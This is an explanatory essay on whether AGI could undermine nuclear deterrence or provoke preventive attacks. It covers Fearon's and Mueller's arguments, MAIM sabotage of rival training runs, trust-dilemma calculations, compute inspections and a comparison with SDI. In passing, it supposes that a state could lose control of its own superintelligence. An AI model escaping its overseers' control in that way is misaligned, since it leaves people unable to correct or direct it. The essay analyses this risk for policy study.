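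Paper codes can still be safe from a superintelligent codebreaker. If the sender combines a message with a truly random key of the same length and never reuses the key, every possible message of that length fits the intercepted text equally well, so the codebreaker could not tell which was right. A spy could still steal the paper with the key on it.

The announcement is also mixed evidence about the value of a lead. Neither company had a monopoly on the ability, and users can protect themselves by moving to the newer standards. But until other countries replace the affected systems, anyone who knows the withheld methods may have a secret advantage over them. That advantage would fall far short of world domination, but it could matter a great deal in a crisis.

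Fearon also cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that no computer could combine sensor data well enough for a disarming strike. This limit deserves less confidence, because proofs that a problem is hard often concern its worst cases or depend on unproved assumptions, and an attacker needs only a good enough answer to one case. Missing information is a firmer obstacle, since no algorithm can recover a sound that never reached a sensor. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that physics limits how much submarine noise can travel through churning seawater.

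The best reply to Fearon is that a defender may not have time to adapt. It may need years to build decoys, replace communications and redesign submarines. If AI greatly improved an attacker's abilities within months, the old defences might fail before the new ones were ready. The attacker could not rehearse the whole strike, but it could practise parts of it by trailing submarines or hiding in a rival's networks.

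An attacker would face delays too, because new sensors and weapons require factories, training and thousands of decisions. Software spreads faster, so a sudden advantage is most plausible in cyberattacks. But Fearon expects damage to a command system to be temporary, and the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. If he is right, lasting domination of a well-prepared nuclear state is unlikely, but there could still be a dangerous period before defences catch up.

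A lead could also matter without overcoming nuclear deterrence. The United States did not threaten nuclear war to stop Russia from invading Ukraine, and Goldstein and Salib expect a country with AGI to do well in wars of that kind. They conclude that if the United States lost the race, it could still defend its own territory but could no longer police the world. Fearon allows that better targeting might help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan.

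Preparing for AGI could itself make nuclear weapons more dangerous. If the United States feared that AI-guided drones might assassinate the president, it could give more people authority to launch. A country could also build a "dead hand" system that fired automatically unless someone regularly stopped it. As Goldstein and Salib warn, such measures would raise the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch, and a government might adopt them even if the AI it feared could never have disarmed it.

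### How a belief could lead to a preventive attack

Karl Mueller of RAND, in the same collection as Fearon, argues that stability depends more on what leaders expect from AGI than on how close AGI really is. His main worry is preventive attack, which aims to stop a rival from gaining a capability it does not yet have. Targets could include data centres, chip factories, power lines, the models or the researchers who build them.

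Mueller divides the path to war into two stages. First, the competition has to make leaders interested in using force, for example because they fear that falling behind would threaten their country's survival. Then they have to decide that attacking is better than waiting. Japan's leaders made that choice in 1941, when they started a disastrous war because the alternative looked worse. Mueller thinks Chinese leaders who expected a decisive American victory in AI might feel much the same.

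A simple model of the second stage says that an attack looks worthwhile when

s × p × L > W.

Here p is the probability leaders assign to the rival gaining a decisive advantage, L is the loss they would then suffer, s is the chance that an attack would prevent that advantage, and W is the expected loss from attacking, including from retaliation. If L is 1,000, W is 100 and s is one half, leaders will favour an attack once they put p above 20 percent. All four quantities are the leaders' own estimates, so a mistaken belief can lead them to start a war as easily as a correct one.

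The model also shows why small attacks are hard to deter. If covert sabotage has an expected cost of only 10 and the same chance of success, it looks worthwhile at any probability above 2 percent. Threats of retaliation are also less effective because saboteurs may hope that nobody will identify them. Mueller notes that attacks subtle enough to hide may also achieve less, but a small attack could still grow into a larger war.

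*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which people played US officials. Participants who thought AGI would give the first country an advantage favoured a more aggressive response, one that would bypass the government's usual procedures. This suggests that the belief and the aggression go together, but it does not prove that the belief caused the aggression, because people who already favoured forceful policies may have been more inclined to believe in such an advantage.

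There are also good reasons to expect restraint. Wars between great powers are expensive, and leaders are usually reluctant to take large risks knowingly. Mueller suggests that China might prefer to let American companies reach AGI first, copy their work and apply it better. Preventive attacks would then destroy research that China wanted to steal. Mazarr, also of RAND, sees little sign that either government expects imminent strategic defeat, though the warning about an "intelligence explosion" in *Qiushi* suggests that Chinese views could change.

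### What each proposed answer requires a state to know

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to deter a bid for an AI monopoly by threatening sabotage. They call the resulting stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Rivals could secretly corrupt a training run or physically damage the equipment. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists cyberattacks on data centres and strikes on energy infrastructure among the methods.

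Sabotage demands more precise intelligence than any of the other proposals. A government would have to know which project was dangerous, where it was and how soon it would become too powerful to stop. If its information were six months old, it might sabotage a training run that had already finished. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where the attack that would trigger retaliation is obvious. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* makes the related objection that deterrence needs a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat, which the proposal does not yet provide.

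Mazarr adds that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. His deeper criticism is that MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first, whereas mutual assured destruction was stable during the Cold War because neither side could gain by doing so.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that capable countries would probably threaten such projects anyway, so governments should adopt measures to make the threats more stable. They may be right that some sabotage is likely whatever the official policy, but a government would still need a way to judge when an attack was justified.

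A government convinced that the winner of a race to AGI will take everything has a reason to hurry whatever its rival is doing, so it appears able to race without knowing much about that rival. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, uses the term "suicide region" for the situation in which both governments know that the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid that the other will get it first. The article describes this as a trap to escape and does not recommend racing.

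Katzke and Futerman accept the racers' assumption that superintelligence would be decisive and argue that racing would still be a mistake. A rival with nuclear weapons would have a strong reason to attack the project before it succeeded. The racer could avoid a serious risk of war only if the rival did not understand the danger, did not know how far the project had got, or expected to win. A government that relied on any of these would have to know what the rival's leaders believed, and it could not learn that from satellite photographs.

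Secrecy is of limited help to a state racing to build AGI, because a rival that can steal the research will keep up, and one that can't has more reason to use force. Even a state that won the race could lose control of its superintelligence, or give the few people who commanded it enough power to overthrow democracy at home.

Katzke and Futerman prefer an agreement not to build superintelligence. They describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back as long as the other does too. In their example, both countries get 10 points if they hold back and 1 if they race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Let q be the probability that the rival holds back. Restraint is then worth 10q points on average and racing is worth

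2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q.

Restraint is the better choice when q is above one ninth (about 11 percent). That threshold depends heavily on the invented scores. If racing alone were worth 9 points, a government would need to be more than 50 percent confident that its rival would hold back. Above 10 points, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, a situation called a prisoner's dilemma. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts from a prisoner's dilemma and reaches a much bleaker result, in which both countries sabotage each other although cooperation would bring the most economic growth.

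Better information could change a government's decision about whether to build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it goes ahead, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. If inspections lowered the 20 percent estimate to 5 percent, it would do better to hold back.

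Miles Brundage proposes something less strict than a ban: common safety and security standards, checks that countries are following them, and rewards or penalties to keep countries in the agreement. Inspectors would track advanced chips and how countries used them. If a country had a million such chips and inspectors could account for the use of 95 percent, the other 50,000 would be what Brundage calls "dark compute". Better algorithms would make those chips more dangerous, so inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit on how many could go unaccounted for.

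Under any such agreement, a government would need to know both where its rival's computers were and what they were doing. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubt that inspectors could separate military from civilian AI without exposing military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe have the stronger case for today's systems, because companies build their most capable models for ordinary customers. They propose instead that leading states and companies put recognisable markers on military AI, which could make weapons easier to identify but would not show how close anyone was to AGI.

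*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper of April 2026, proposes a strategy meant to make the date of AGI matter less (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026). The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against a rival's AI-enabled forces. The priority is to avoid disaster however the technology develops and to keep future leaders' options open. The strategy does not aim to win the race or slow it down.

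This strategy requires officials to know what kinds of attack are possible, but not to predict when China will reach AGI. They can add backup power or spread computers across more sites without knowing the date. They would still need intelligence about new Chinese weapons and a way to identify who was behind a covert attack. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience is also a competitive advantage, because a country's gain from AI depends partly on how well it limits accidents, misuse and disruption.

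Resilience has drawbacks. Governments and companies must pay for most of it in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever they left unprotected. Private owners may resist measures that make their systems less efficient. Resilience also conflicts with MAIM, since a country that nobody can sabotage is free to race. Still, resilience is the most sensible place to start when governments know little about each other's progress, because it remains useful if their forecasts are wrong.

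### Where the comparison with SDI holds and where it fails

The comparison with SDI is most useful for judging the claim that AGI would defeat nuclear deterrence. Soviet engineers found ways to get missiles past a shield without building one of their own. Fearon relies on the same advantage, which is that a deterring state needs only some of its weapons to survive, while an attacker has to find or stop almost all of them. In both cases the deterring state can plan countermeasures before the threatening system exists and install them only if needed.

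AI also raises much the same dispute over capability and intent as SDI did. Gorbachev would not accept Reagan's assurance that SDI was defensive, and Chinese leaders have similar reasons to doubt American promises about AI. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and hoped for an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed. A Chinese planner would find little comfort in those statements even if Amodei's intentions were entirely peaceful.

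As with SDI, enthusiasts for AGI can frighten a rival by promising too much. Mueller advises the country in the lead not to exaggerate AGI's military potential, but he recognises that companies have a strong incentive to exaggerate it because they need investors. The US government has less control over these companies' claims than it had over SDI's official publicity.

The technologies themselves are very different.

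| | SDI in the 1980s | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Beam weapons far short of the power needed | Models already do useful work for hundreds of millions of people |
| Main developers | A government programme and its contractors | Private companies |
| Uses | Mostly missile defence | Much civilian and military work |
| Ways for a rival to catch up | Build its own lasers and satellites | Train its own models, copy published methods or steal model weights |

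Soviet scientists who dismissed SDI's near-term prospects could point to lasers that were far too weak. A sceptic cannot dismiss AI this way, because it already works. Fearon questions what a very capable AI could do to nuclear forces, so he could be right about deterrence even if AGI arrived tomorrow.

AI's many uses also limit what countermeasures can achieve. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, covers AI's effects on military force, on the resources behind national power and on governments' ability to understand a changing world. A decoy may protect a missile from interception, but it doesn't offset a rival's faster economic growth or better intelligence analysis. Fearon argues that even a much richer rival could not safely conquer a nuclear state. His argument is reassuring about invasion, but less so about trade, influence or wars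 over other countries.

Commercial development makes restraint harder to negotiate. At Reykjavik, Gorbachev could ask Reagan to keep SDI in the laboratory because one government controlled the programme and nobody depended on it. AI has been in commercial use for years, so a limit on it would affect businesses and customers in the competing countries. But rivals can study models that companies sell or give away, so a lead in AI may be harder to keep than a lead in secret weapons.

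AI can also speed up its own development, which a laser could not do. Mueller includes this ability in his definition of AGI. SDI's technical problems gave Soviet leaders years to learn that they could live with it. If AI begins to solve the problems that slow its own progress, governments may have much less time to correct a mistaken fear or prepare for a real threat.
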